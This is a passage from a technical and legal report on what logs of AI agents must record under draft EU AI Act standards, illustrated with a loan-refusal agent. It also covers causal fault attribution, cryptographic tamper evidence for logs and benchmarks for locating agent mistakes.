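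| Question about the refusal | Would the firm have to log the answer? |
|---|---|
| Which model version made the decision? | Very probably, because an authority must be able to check it against the version on the market |
| Did the agent fall back on an old score? | Probably, as part of error handling |
| What score did the bureau send? | The firm would probably log the score that the agent received, but neither draft appears to require a record from the bureau |
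| Did the score reflect another person's unpaid bill? | Probably only if the firm had identified mistaken identity as a risk |
| Could a loan officer have stopped the refusal? | Probably not, though the documentation must describe how the agent interacts with human controllers |

The example of the unpaid bill shows that a log's usefulness depends heavily on the quality of the risk analysis. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, so a firm that received several complaints about mistaken identity would presumably have to reconsider what it logs. That would help later applicants, but no one could add the missing data to an entry from January.

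The drafts leave a lot to the provider's judgment. The ISO requirements include qualifiers such as "as appropriate", "as applicable" and "technically feasible", and the provider is the first to decide what they mean. There is a reasonable case for this, because the same standards have to work for an insulin pump, a recruitment tool and a police camera, and a list long enough for all three would make each record a lot of irrelevant data. The ISO draft's introduction adds that logging costs money, makes systems more complex and can slow them down.

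Under the presumption of conformity, an authority that thought the loan log recorded too little would have to prove it, while the firm could point to a documented risk analysis and a standard that required it to follow one. A short list of compulsory fields would reduce this problem without burdening anyone much. Every entry could carry a timestamp, a source, a version and a link to related entries, and risk could determine what else the firm logs.

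### How well the drafts fit agents

The drafts do not exclude agents. Their definition of an event is broad enough to include any tool call. The ISO draft also covers several sources of information that matter for agents, including communication between a system and its components, the use of external data, and handoffs of decisions between AI systems. It gives screenshots as an example of a free-form log entry, which would suit an agent that operates a computer by clicking on the screen.

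But these are only things that a log "can" include. The trigger headings cover a user's request and its outcome, but none names what an agent does in between, such as making a plan, calling a tool, obtaining a permission or passing a task to another agent. CEN's examples of events in the European draft are mostly about sensor readings, processor load, prediction accuracy and data quality, which suggests the committee had factories or classifiers in mind.

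This matters little for the four-step loan agent, since a competent engineer would log the retrieval and the tool call anyway. It matters more for an agent that makes hundreds of calls over several hours and hands parts of the job to other agents. Its provider might log only the request, the errors and the result, and argue that its risk analysis required nothing else. An investigator would then know what the agent had been asked to do and how the job ended, but couldn't find the step that went wrong. An authority could object that such a log doesn't allow enough reconstruction. It would have a strong argument for a risky agent, but would have to make that argument itself because it isn't in the drafts.

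The drafts cover human control over agents more fully. The ISO text defines a "transfer of control" as one controller handing over to another, where a controller can be an authorised human or an external agent. Under its design clause, the firm must log relevant events that controllers cause or observe. If a loan officer took over an application from the agent, these provisions would support a log entry at that moment, and a later reader could tell whether the officer or the agent had made the decision.

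### Guidance that firms can use now

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation manages its AI systems, is already in use. Slovenia's standards body, SIST, published the European edition in May 2026 (*Information technology*, 2026). ISO/IEC 42001's control on event logs requires an organisation to decide at which stages of a system's life it will keep logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. On that point it goes further than Article 12 of the AI Act. But an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so, and a certificate shows that the organisation has a management process, not that its log of a particular refusal is adequate. CEN wrote a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, for the AI Act.

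Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), developed a more practical guide to record-keeping through the country's regulatory sandbox, where companies and authorities try out the Act's requirements together. It offers non-binding recommendations until the harmonised standards are ready. AESIA planned to update the guide after legislators amended the Act.

The guide's method resembles that of the two drafts, but the guide breaks it into steps. The firm starts with its list of measures against risk and decides which ones need a record as evidence. It then defines each record's objectives and scope, designs the fields, names the people responsible and documents the decision. It should repeat these steps periodically and whenever the system's context changes.

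The guide also lists nineteen kinds of information that records often contain, including a unique identifier, the model's version and configuration, the input data and its source, the output, any alerts, and relationships with other records. A loan log with all of these would record the bureau as the source of the score, show the cut-off of 600 as a setting, and link the four entries to one another. The list covers user authorisation but has no field for handing tasks between agents, a weakness it shares with the drafts.

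AESIA is more specific than the ISO draft about how to handle records once they are made. Access records should show who opened a file, with what level of permission, when and from where. Staff can consult a copy to protect the original. Someone must authorise and document each deletion. Nobody may destroy records involved in legal proceedings until their deletion is authorised, a rule that Article 19 of the Act does not contain. If the applicant sued the bank in the fifth month, this rule would protect her entries from routine deletion in the sixth.

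The guide is a limited preview of the standards. It cites prEN 18229-1 under an earlier title that also covered transparency and human oversight, which CEN has since moved into separate parts. A firm that follows the guide gets no presumption of conformity, and authorities outside Spain may judge differently what is enough.

Its worked examples are still the most concrete official advice in these documents on what to put in a log. For a biometric system that checks work attendance, the suggested record includes the confidence of each match and any software updates. The Act's list for remote biometric systems omits both. For a system that recommends employees for promotion, the record includes each candidate's education, experience and skills, as well as the scores, the decision and the reasons for it. By analogy, the loan agent would record the credit history behind the score of 571, and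 the applicant's adviser could look for the unpaid bill. The software firm would then have to keep that history from engineers who had no reason to read it.

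## What a log must contain to support a conclusion

Under the ISO and European drafts, a firm chooses what to log based on risk. An older line of research starts with the oversight the system needs. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, argues that this is the best way to choose records. The designer first determines who must answer to whom, for which outcomes and for what purpose, and then identifies the records the overseer would need.

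Credit scoring is one of Kroll's examples. To check whether a score reflects the risk of default, a reviewer would need scores and repayment histories. To check how loan officers use the score, the reviewer would need to know when they overruled it. The reviewer could detect discrimination across the whole lending market only by examining the decisions of many banks.

### Working backwards from the reviewer

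*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies this approach to the whole process around an automated decision, from the conception of the system to its use, its consequences and any later investigation. People take part in that process, so the record should include their actions too. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) restates that such records should be relevant to what the organisation must answer for, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate, and comprehensible to the reader. Proportionality is a reason not to copy the applicant's whole credit record into a log that every engineer can open, and comprehensibility is a reason not to hand her thousands of lines of raw model input.

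Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a stricter requirement for traceability than either standards draft. It says records should connect what a system did to how and why its makers built it, so that a reader can understand why it behaves as it does. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that even a traced record does not establish whether an action was justified. A very good loan log could link the refusal to the score, the score to the bureau, and the cut-off of 600 to the manager who approved it, but people could still disagree about whether 600 is fair.

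Companies seem to choose their records mostly for their own purposes. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisation recorded information automatically. The most common reason, which 74% gave, was to monitor or improve performance. Only 15% thought their organisation was failing to record something it should. This is weak evidence that a regulator would find the records adequate, because the researchers recruited respondents through an online platform and most had five years' experience or less.

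### When a record can settle a question of fact

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Jeroen Janssen defines a test of adequacy that applies only to yes-or-no questions about particular events and how they relate. A record is adequate for such a question if some procedure could reliably derive the true answer from it, so it fails if the answer depends on something outside the record.

A simple way to apply the test is to look for two different histories that would leave the same log. Suppose that at one bank a loan officer can cancel a refusal before it takes effect, and at another bank nobody can. Both banks could produce the same four entries, so those entries can't show whether anyone could have intervened.

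Janssen's evidentiary-adequacy criterion names two things that a record needs. One is typing, which places an event in a legal category, such as "protected data" or "external recipient". The other is the relation that the answer turns on, for example that one item derives from another, or that a permission was valid when the agent used it. Janssen works through four questions:

| Question | What a bare log shows | What the record must add |
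|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The system sent something | The category of the data and the kind of boundary it crossed |
| Could a human have intervened? | The action ran | Who had authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file, and which side of the barrier each was on |
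| Was delegated authority valid? | The agent used the authority | The grant, its scope, any withdrawal and the moment of use |

An information barrier can be breached even when every action is allowed. One agent may be permitted to read confidential papers about a deal, and another to send messages to a trading desk. The barrier is breached if information from the papers reaches a message. A log with perfect timestamps would show a read followed by a send, which is grounds for suspicion but doesn't establish a breach. Recording where each piece of information came from would help, although it would miss information that an employee read on one screen and typed into another.

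A log must meet this criterion to support a conclusion, but Janssen says explicitly that meeting it is not sufficient. A well-labelled record may still be incomplete, selective or false. Tamper evidence can reveal later changes to a log, but it can't supply a missing label or link.

A log can therefore satisfy the letter of a recording duty and still not support a finding. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording, but on its face it doesn't require the labels and relations in the table. The bank might meet the duty by keeping its four entries for six months, yet be unable to show that a loan officer could have intervened, which is the subject of the Act's separate article on human oversight. Janssen grades this legal reading as contestable. An authority could reply that an Article 12 log must help the deployer monitor the system, and that a log with no trace of human authority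 doesn't. It would then have to persuade a court that this general purpose implies a requirement for such a specific entry.

The argument for necessity is sound but easy to make, because Janssen defines a bare log as one without the relevant facts and then shows that those facts are missing. This does not establish how often real logs are this bare, and Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if deployed systems already recorded typing and relations. Janssen's own table also casts doubt on the claim that a record always needs both. In it, the question about protected data needs only extra categories, and the question about human intervention needs only extra relations. One could broaden the terms by counting the crossing of a boundary as a relation, but the criterion would then amount to little more than "record the facts that the answer depends on".

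That advice is still useful, and following it doesn't always require longer entries. If the loan agent's documentation states that every credit record is personal data, the entries don't need to repeat it.

The criterion doesn't cover fairness and non-discrimination because they are properties of many decisions taken together. To test for them, the bank would also need a lawful way to know which group each applicant belonged to.

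### Finding the step that caused the outcome

Questions about causes are harder. Mahale asks what a log must contain for anyone to work out which step of an agent's run produced the result. The natural method is to change one step, let the rest of the run continue, and see how much the result changes. But language models choose their words partly at random, so later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the investigator's change.

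Mahale shows the problem with a chain of four steps, numbered from 0, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is a coin toss that has no influence on the result.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, also a coin toss.
- Step 2 is another coin toss with no influence.
- Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value with probability *q* = 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

The result is *w* × (step 1) + (1 − *w*) × (step 3), with *w* = 0.5. The retrieval therefore affects the result both directly and through the tool call. In the run under investigation, the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the result is 1.

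Suppose the investigator redraws step 0 and lets every later step run with fresh randomness. The retrieval now comes out as 1 only half the time, so the average result falls to 0.5 and step 0 gets an effect of −0.50, although it did nothing. Redrawing the retrieval, which was the decisive step, gives the same average and the same effect. The two steps look equally responsible because redrawing step 0 also redraws the retrieval. Mahale proves that their scores are equal on every run of this chain, so more runs wouldn't separate them.

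If the investigator reuses the random numbers from the original run, changing step 0 has zero effect, because the retrieval's coin lands the same way as before and the result stays at 1. If the investigator redraws the retrieval, the tool call still uses its original random number, 0.770. That is below 0.9, so the tool call copies whatever the retrieval produces. The result is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, for an effect of −0.50.

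| Step | Role | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with original randomness | Direct effect, with later steps held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Reusing the randomness fixes one error, but it can still assign zero effect to a step that influenced the result. On about one run in ten, the tool call's random number is 0.9 or more, and the tool call returns the opposite of the retrieval. The result is then 0.5 whether the retrieval gives 1 and the tool call gives 0, or the other way around. The retrieval's direct influence and its influence through the tool call cancel, so it gets an effect of exactly zero, like the idle steps. An investigator can find the retrieval's direct effect on those runs, which is 0.25 in size, by holding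 the tool call at its original value and changing only the retrieval.

The two paths cancel exactly only when they have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weights, found no exact cancellation, and kept 0.5 as the worst case. Real systems will rarely be exactly balanced, but near-balance is also a problem. With a weight of 0.6, the retrieval's total effect on a reversed run would be 0.10 in size, against a direct effect of 0.30, so an investigator who looked only at the total would badly underrate the retrieval's influence.

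### Why the randomness belongs in the log

If a log holds only inputs and outputs, an investigator who reruns later steps has to use new random numbers, and may blame an idle step. The original random numbers also help explain a score of zero, by showing whether a step was idle or its influences cancelled out. In Mahale's chain, an investigator could work this out from the values alone, since a retrieval of 1 followed by a tool call of 0 must be a reversal. This isn't possible with a language model's output, because the chosen word doesn't show which word the same random number would have produced under a different prompt.

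A log can store a key from which software recalculates the random numbers, instead of storing every number. Mahale requires that the key depend only on the run's identifier, the step number and the repetition number. If it depended on the text, or on the order in which calls arrived, the changed run would draw different numbers, and the investigator would again face the situation in the first column of the table. This method also requires that the rest of the run can be repeated, which is far from guaranteed.

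Reusing the numbers also becomes less effective as the changed run drifts from the original. A model picks a word by comparing a random number with a list of probabilities, so when the probabilities shift, the same number may select a different word. Mahale measured this on artificial lists of 32 words. When 18% of the probability had moved, simple reuse picked the same word about 41% of the time, while the best possible method did so 82% of the time. On lists of 100,000 words, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary, simple reuse could fall below 1%, while the best method stayed at 82%. The best method needs the original probabilities, so the log must include them too. Mahale has not tried either method on a real language model.

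Randomness also matters because, as Kroll points out, an operator can run a computerised lottery millions of times and announce the winner it prefers, and that draw will look fair. A bank could likewise rerun an agent until the agent refused an applicant, then keep only the last run. To rule this out, the log would have to cover every attempt.

### Mahale's twelve requirements

Mahale's specification has twelve requirements in three cumulative levels. A log that meets the first four lets a reader reconstruct the run. A log that also meets the next five lets an investigator rerun a step under changed conditions. The last three are for conclusions that somebody will contest.

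| Purpose | Requirement | What to record or ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | R1. Order | An identifier for the run, a number for each step, and the step whose output it used |
| Reconstruct | R2. Step type | Whether the step was a model call, tool call, retrieval, memory read, memory write or branch |
| Reconstruct | R3. Content | Every input and output, or a cryptographic fingerprint of each, with the content still retrievable |
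| Reconstruct | R4. Outcome rule | The version of the rule that defines the outcome, which must not itself call a model |
| Rerun | R5. Randomness | The key behind every random choice |
| Rerun | R6. Probabilities | The model's probabilities at each choice, or enough data to rebuild them |
| Rerun | R7. Computing setup | Versions of the model and software, and the hardware that ran them |
| Rerun | R8. Tool effects | Whether a repeated call to each tool would change anything outside the system, and whether one could undo it |
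| Rerun | R9. Outside data | What each tool read, and when |
| Contest | R10. Retention | The record lasts as long as the technical documentation |
| Contest | R11. Completeness | One party answers for the whole record, or the parties share a key and state who holds which part |
| Contest | R12. Signs and exclusions | Whether each effect was positive or negative, and how often a derived ratio was undefined |

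The reason for R12 is that the share of a step's effect that passed through later steps can be meaningless when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In one of Mahale's examples, a step has a total effect of +0.30, made up of −0.10 directly and +0.40 through a later step. The share is then 133%, and a reader would need to see the signs of both effects to know why.

According to Mahale, most tracing tools already provide the first level, and no provision of the AI Act requires the second. The specification lists twelve conditions under which causal analysis is possible, but meeting them all wouldn't guarantee that the analysis was right.

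### The loan agent under these tests

The refusal of 12 January 2028 needs much less of this than one might expect, because the rule is fixed and requires refusal below 600. If an investigator redraws the model's decision, it is a refusal every time, so its measured effect is zero. Mahale warns against drawing conclusions from that zero, because an investigator can't measure the effect of a step that never varies. The sensible experiment is to replace the score of 571 with 671 and see whether the decision changes. If the agent really applies the rule, anybody can work out the result by hand. The evidence that matters is the credit bureau's own record of the score it sent, which comes under R11.

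If the model also weighed a paragraph in which the applicant explained a gap in her employment, the same application might succeed on one draw and fail on the next. To find out whether the paragraph or the score made the difference, an investigator would want the random key, the computing setup and preferably the probabilities. Under R8, the investigator would also need to know that repeating entry 4 would put a second refusal on the applicant's file, so the rerun would have to use a stand-in for the bank's loan system. How much a firm should log therefore depends partly on how much discretion it gives the model.

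R3 and R9 would help the applicant most because they require the log to keep what the credit-record tool returned, including the unpaid bill that belongs to someone else. The firm would have to restrict who could open those entries.

Even with a complete log, people may disagree about the cause because they mean different things by it. Mahale compared two rules on 60 runs of the four-step chain. Jaineet Shah's rule, which looks for the last step that still had a clear effect, picked the tool call every time. The other rule, which looks for the step with the largest effect under the original randomness, picked the retrieval 52 times. Shah's rule finds the point where the outcome was settled, which would interest a bank deciding where to add a human check. An applicant who wants to know what to correct would care more about the retrieval. Anyone who reports "the cause" of the refusal should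 state which rule they used.

### Whether the extra detail is worth its cost

Most legal questions about the loan don't require measuring the influence of each step. To decide whether the bank relied on inaccurate data, a court would need the score, its source and the decision. Mahale accepts that even the right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't extend to individual components. Kroll makes a comparison with human officials. We ask them for reasons at a level the reader can use, not for an account of their neurons.

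There are exceptions. Article 73(6) of the AI Act, which the deferral did not change, requires providers to investigate serious incidents. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Mahale observes that the article does not specify what record the investigation should use. A software firm with the same agent at twenty banks also has a practical reason to find the faulty step. It seems reasonable to expect every high-risk agent to meet the first level, and to reserve the second for agents with real discretion whose mistakes could do serious harm.

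There is little evidence for going further. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether the features that tracing tools make prominent, such as a step's duration or output length, identify the steps that caused a decision. No live regulated system was available, so Mahale published the plan without results. Janssen has also published only a plan. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a bare log, one using a log with links, and one using a log with links and legal categories. They could also answer that the record was insufficient. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the one with the fullest record, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. The mathematics shows that some analyses are impossible without certain records, but nobody has yet shown that investigators who have those records reach better conclusions.

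Cost is a serious objection to some of the requirements and a weak one to others. Storing all content and outside data (R3 and R9) gets more expensive with every run, and Mahale expects R6 to be the most expensive requirement and the most likely to be dropped in negotiations. These are reasoned estimates, since no provider has tried to meet the requirements. Recording more can also make the records worse. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 16% of respondents reported problems such as missing details or irrelevant and excessive information, and 23% had seen employees resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people changing information in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit.

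The order of steps, their types and the computing setup add only a few fields to each entry. The random key adds no burden if the designer plans for it, but no one can add it to a run that has already happened. The software firm's main difficulty would be getting the key, because another company runs the language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which researchers wrote with a bank's development and compliance teams, describes the same dependence in recruitment, where a firm that builds on another company's model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance. The amended AI Act's written agreement between a provider and its suppliers would be the obvious place to ask for the key, the model version and the computing setup before the first applicant is refused.

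## What cryptography can prove about a log

Even if a log holds every fact an investigator needs, a bank could edit it after an applicant complains. Cryptographic techniques can show that nobody has changed a log since a certain moment, though not that it was true or complete at that moment. These techniques are decades old and need little computing power, but Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention tamper evidence and the ISO draft leaves it optional.

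### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Anyone who kept the hash of entry 2 of the loan log could therefore check later whether the entry had changed, without keeping the entry itself.

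In a hash chain, each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the loan log is a hash chain, and an employee changes the score in entry 2 from 571 to 517 to make the refusal look less close. In the table, letters stand for the 32-byte hashes.

| Entry | Content after the change | Previous entry's hash, as stored | Previous entry's hash, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for €12,000 | None | None |
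| 2 | Score 517 (originally 571) | A | A |
| 3 | Refuse | B | X: no match |
| 4 | Refusal recorded | C | C |

The check fails at entry 3. The employee can replace B with X there, but this changes the hash of entry 3, which then no longer matches the C in entry 4. If the employee also corrects entry 4, the chain is consistent and the check no longer detects the forgery. No entry follows entry 4, so the employee can alter or remove it without breaking a link. A chain can reveal a careful forgery only if someone else holds a copy of the latest hash.

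*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect older log entries on a machine that an attacker later takes over. The machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a code over the latest hash in the chain, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. An attacker who arrives after entry 3 finds only the key for entry 4. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the attacker can't recover the earlier keys or produce a valid code for an altered entry 2. The trusted computer can recalculate every key from the first, so it will detect the change.

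The scheme protects a log better against an intruder than against a bank that runs the logging machine. It assumes that the machine erases its old keys, but the bank could keep the first one. Kelsey later wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted by Travis H. in *Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006).

### Hash trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain is slow because the auditor needs everything between that entry and the latest hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that, for a log of 80 million events, the auditor would need about 800 MB of data. The paper's proposed design, based on a hash tree, reduces this to about 3 KB.

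A hash tree combines hashes in pairs. For the loan log, the software would:

- hash the four entries to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*
- hash *a* and *b* together to get *g*, and *c* and *d* together to get *h*
- hash *g* and *h* together to get a single hash, the root.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the bank gives the auditor the entry along with *a* and *h*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *b*, combines it with *a* to get *g*, combines that with *h*, and compares the result with the root received earlier. If somebody has changed 571 to 517, then *b*, *g* and the calculated root all differ, and the comparison fails.

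The proof for four entries takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. A million entries need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash, and a billion need 30, or 960 bytes. By this count, 80 million entries need 27 hashes. Crosby and Wallach's proof is larger, partly because it also includes a path through the tree to the newest entry.

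Crosby and Wallach also found a way to search a log without trusting whoever runs it. The agent could label each refusal as it writes the entry, and each hash higher in the tree would cover a note of whether any entry below it has that label. If an authority asked for all refusals, the bank could leave out branches that contain none, and the authority could check that every missing branch was unlabelled. This would be very useful for detecting discrimination, because the bank couldn't choose which refusals to show. A similar method lets the bank delete old entries and prove that it deleted only those it was allowed to. Both methods require the designer to choose the kinds of label before the log begins and the agent to label its entries correctly.

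Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when the researchers moved the signing elsewhere.

### A signed summary held by somebody else

The root is good evidence only if the bank can't replace it unnoticed. The bank can sign the root, along with the time and the number of entries, and give this signed summary to an outside party such as an auditor. The signature stops the bank from later denying that it issued that root. The auditor doesn't need to see the entries, so the applicant's debts stay private.

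Certificate Transparency applies this design to the web. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and an authority that issues a bank's certificate to an impostor puts the bank's customers at risk. Certificate authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, which a bank can search for certificates it never requested. Browsers eventually made this logging compulsory. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes the tree as essentially the one that Crosby and Wallach proposed.

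Their specification also sets out how an operator can prove that it has only added entries to a log. If a log grows from four entries to seven, the new root is the hash of the old root combined with one hash that covers the three new entries, so the operator needs to supply only that hash. Other sizes can require more hashes, but a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

When a certificate log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. After that time, anyone who has the promise can demand proof of inclusion, and if the log can't provide it, that is evidence of misconduct. A bank could give applicants a similar receipt with its decisions. Applicants still couldn't read the log, but an investigator could use their receipts to check whether the bank had kept the entries.

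The comparison is limited because anyone can read a certificate log and notice a wrong entry, whereas a loan log is confidential. An auditor who holds only the loan log's roots could not tell that a score was wrong.

### A draft format for agents

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, combines a chain, optional signatures and a list of fields in one format for agent logs. The version of August 2026 has twelve mandatory fields:

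- identifiers for the entry, the agent, the agent's version and the session, which is one bounded run
- the time, the type of action, its details, its outcome, and whether the system wrote the entry before, during or after the action
- the identifier and hash of the previous entry
- a "trust level" for how firmly others have verified the agent's identity.

There are seven types of action: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegation to another agent, escalation to a human, errors, and changes such as starting or stopping. These are much closer to what agents do than the triggers in the ISO draft. But none of them covers a user's request, so the application for €12,000 would have to go into another entry as a hash. The language model's identifier is optional, which is a poor choice for a log meant to reveal substantial modifications.

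The software first puts each entry into a standard form, because two programs could otherwise compute different hashes for the same content. It then places the SHA-256 hash of that form in the next entry. The last entry of a session includes one more hash that summarises the chain. Sharif estimates that this takes about 0.11 milliseconds per entry, plus one or two milliseconds for a signature, and that an agent that writes 10,000 entries a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 GB of storage a year.

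That speed also helps forgers, who could rebuild an unsigned chain of a million entries in under two minutes. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, keeping the session summaries in a separate store that permits only additions, preferably run by somebody other than the agent's operator.

For high-risk systems, the agent's log must contain an authorisation entry before any action that changes something outside the system. The loan log would then show that the refusal was authorised before it reached the bank's loan system. But the hash can't confirm that the entry was written before the action. In the draft's example, an entry for a sanctions check is labelled as written before the check, yet it records that the check took 145 milliseconds.

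The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and replaces them with hashes. This would hide the applicant's debts from engineers, but it would also hide the score of 571 from every reader, and the bank would have to keep the credit record in another system. Sharif is also too confident that nobody can recover data from a hash. There are only 900 three-digit numbers, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match, unless the software had hashed the score together with an unpredictable value.

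Deletion is another weak point. When someone exercises the right to erasure, the bank replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash. One section of the draft allows checkers to accept the resulting mismatch, but another requires them to flag every mismatch as tampering. If checkers accept it, the bank could delete an entry it wants to hide and falsely claim that someone had requested the erasure.

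### The draft's standing and its account of the law

Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Drafts expire after six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. Sharif submitted the first version in March 2026. The IETF's website listed it as an individual document with no stream, meaning that no IETF group had adopted it. The "Standards Track" label on the draft is the author's intended status for it.

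Three competing proposals are also individual drafts. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own record. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses on work that agents pass to one another. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) focuses on showing that a record matches what the agent did.

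Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with the AI Act, but the legal account has serious errors:

- It claims that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. In the European Commission's text, that paragraph lists the purposes of logging and doesn't mention standards.
- It gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. This was correct in March, but the Official Journal of the European Union published the deferral to December 2027 and August 2028 on 24 July, almost four weeks before the draft's second version.
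- Its checklist treats the required contents for remote biometric identification as if they applied to every high-risk system. It also cites them as Article 12(1), when they are in Article 12(3).
- It attributes the six-month retention period to Article 12, when the period is in Articles 19 and 26.
- It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a 2023 standard on life cycle processes, when it is the unfinished standard on logging.

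The errors don't affect the cryptography, but a firm that relied on the checklist would misunderstand its duties. Using the format also doesn't give the firm a presumption of conformity.

### False entries, missing entries and second logs

If a software fault corrupts the score before the agent writes entry 2, the chain will protect the wrong score. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious source can insert bad data, and their method shows only that nobody has hidden or changed that data since.

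An event that nobody recorded has no hash, so its absence doesn't break the chain. In Sharif's format, even recorded events can disappear undetected, because each session is a separate chain. The bank could delete the run of 12 January, and every other chain would still pass verification. It could hide discarded reruns in the same way. Numbering all sessions in one sequence would reveal the gap if an outsider had already seen a later number. Otherwise the bank could renumber the remaining sessions.

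The bank might also keep two logs and show one to the authority and the other to its auditor, with valid hashes and signatures in both. Laurie and colleagues warn that the operator of a certificate log can do this too. The usual remedy is for recipients to compare the roots they have received, but their specification doesn't define how. Crosby and Wallach's design needs at least one honest auditor and some way to get every root to an auditor. Outside witnesses could make such checks routine by signing a new root only if it extends the last one they saw. *AGTP-LOG* leaves the witness role to be defined in a later version.

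| Partial remedy | What it can reveal | Cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate recorder between the agent and its tools | Actions that the agent leaves out of its own log | Another component to run, and a decision on whether the agent must stop if it fails | Actions that bypass the recorder |
| Independent second source, such as the credit bureau's signed reply | Entries that misstate what the source sent | The source must keep its records and agree to disclose them | Mistakes by the source, such as a stranger's unpaid bill |
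| Outside witnesses | Rewritten or conflicting logs | Somebody must pay them and keep them online | Entries that were false from the start |
| Sequence numbers | Missing entries and missing runs | Little on one machine, more when many must share a sequence | Events that never received a number |

Sharif argues that a separate recorder has no incentive to omit or alter entries, but this is true only if a separate organisation runs it. A bank that controls both the agent and the recorder has the same reasons to edit either log.

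None of these methods prevents someone from destroying a log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing this requires storage that nobody can overwrite, or a paper printout. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes that standards require "immutable logs" with tamper detection for safety-relevant functions. Hashes would detect tampering, but a standard would also have to specify storage that prevents overwriting.

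The less often the bank lodges its root, the longer an employee has to rewrite an entry. If the bank lodges it only at midnight, the employee has almost fifteen hours to rewrite an entry made at 09:14. According to Sharif, an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so getting one for each of 10,000 daily entries would add 8 to 33 minutes of waiting a day. Lodging one root a minute would take 1,440 requests a day, however many entries the agent wrote, and would leave the employee about a minute.

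## Experiments on finding faults from logs

Even if outsiders can prove that nobody has altered the loan log, somebody still has to find the fault in it. Since 2025, researchers have tested fault-finding by giving a reader, nearly always a language model, the log of a failed agent run and asking which step went wrong. People usually supply the correct answers used for scoring.

### How often models find the first mistake

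*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAVERSE, a benchmark built from 1,423 agent runs. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run that had one, and a third settled disagreements. Six language models then tried to find the same mistakes.

| Task | Failed runs | Best score, exact step | Best score, within three steps |
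|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 306 | 26.8% | 48.7% |
| Working at a command line | 541 | 32.3% | 54.2% |
| Biological data analysis | 38 | 63.2% | 84.2% |

The biology runs were much shorter, averaging about ten steps against roughly thirty for the others. The last column probably matters more to an investigator, who can read a few neighbouring entries once pointed to the right part of the log. The six models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled runs located mistakes more accurately than the general-purpose models they compared it with, so some of the low scores are due to the models reading the logs rather than to the logs themselves.

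The models were better at telling whether a run had failed at all, but they still flagged some sound runs and missed some failed ones. In software engineering, about two in five of the runs that GPT-5.5 flagged were sound, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. Checking only the last step of a run would not help much, because it looked correct in 84% of the failed software and command-line runs.

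### Who&When and TRAIL

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark of this kind. It has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Given the log of a failure, a method must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time.

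Later systems have done much better on part of the benchmark. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best published step scores are now 52% on the runs of automatically assembled agent teams and 28% on the runs of a hand-built team.

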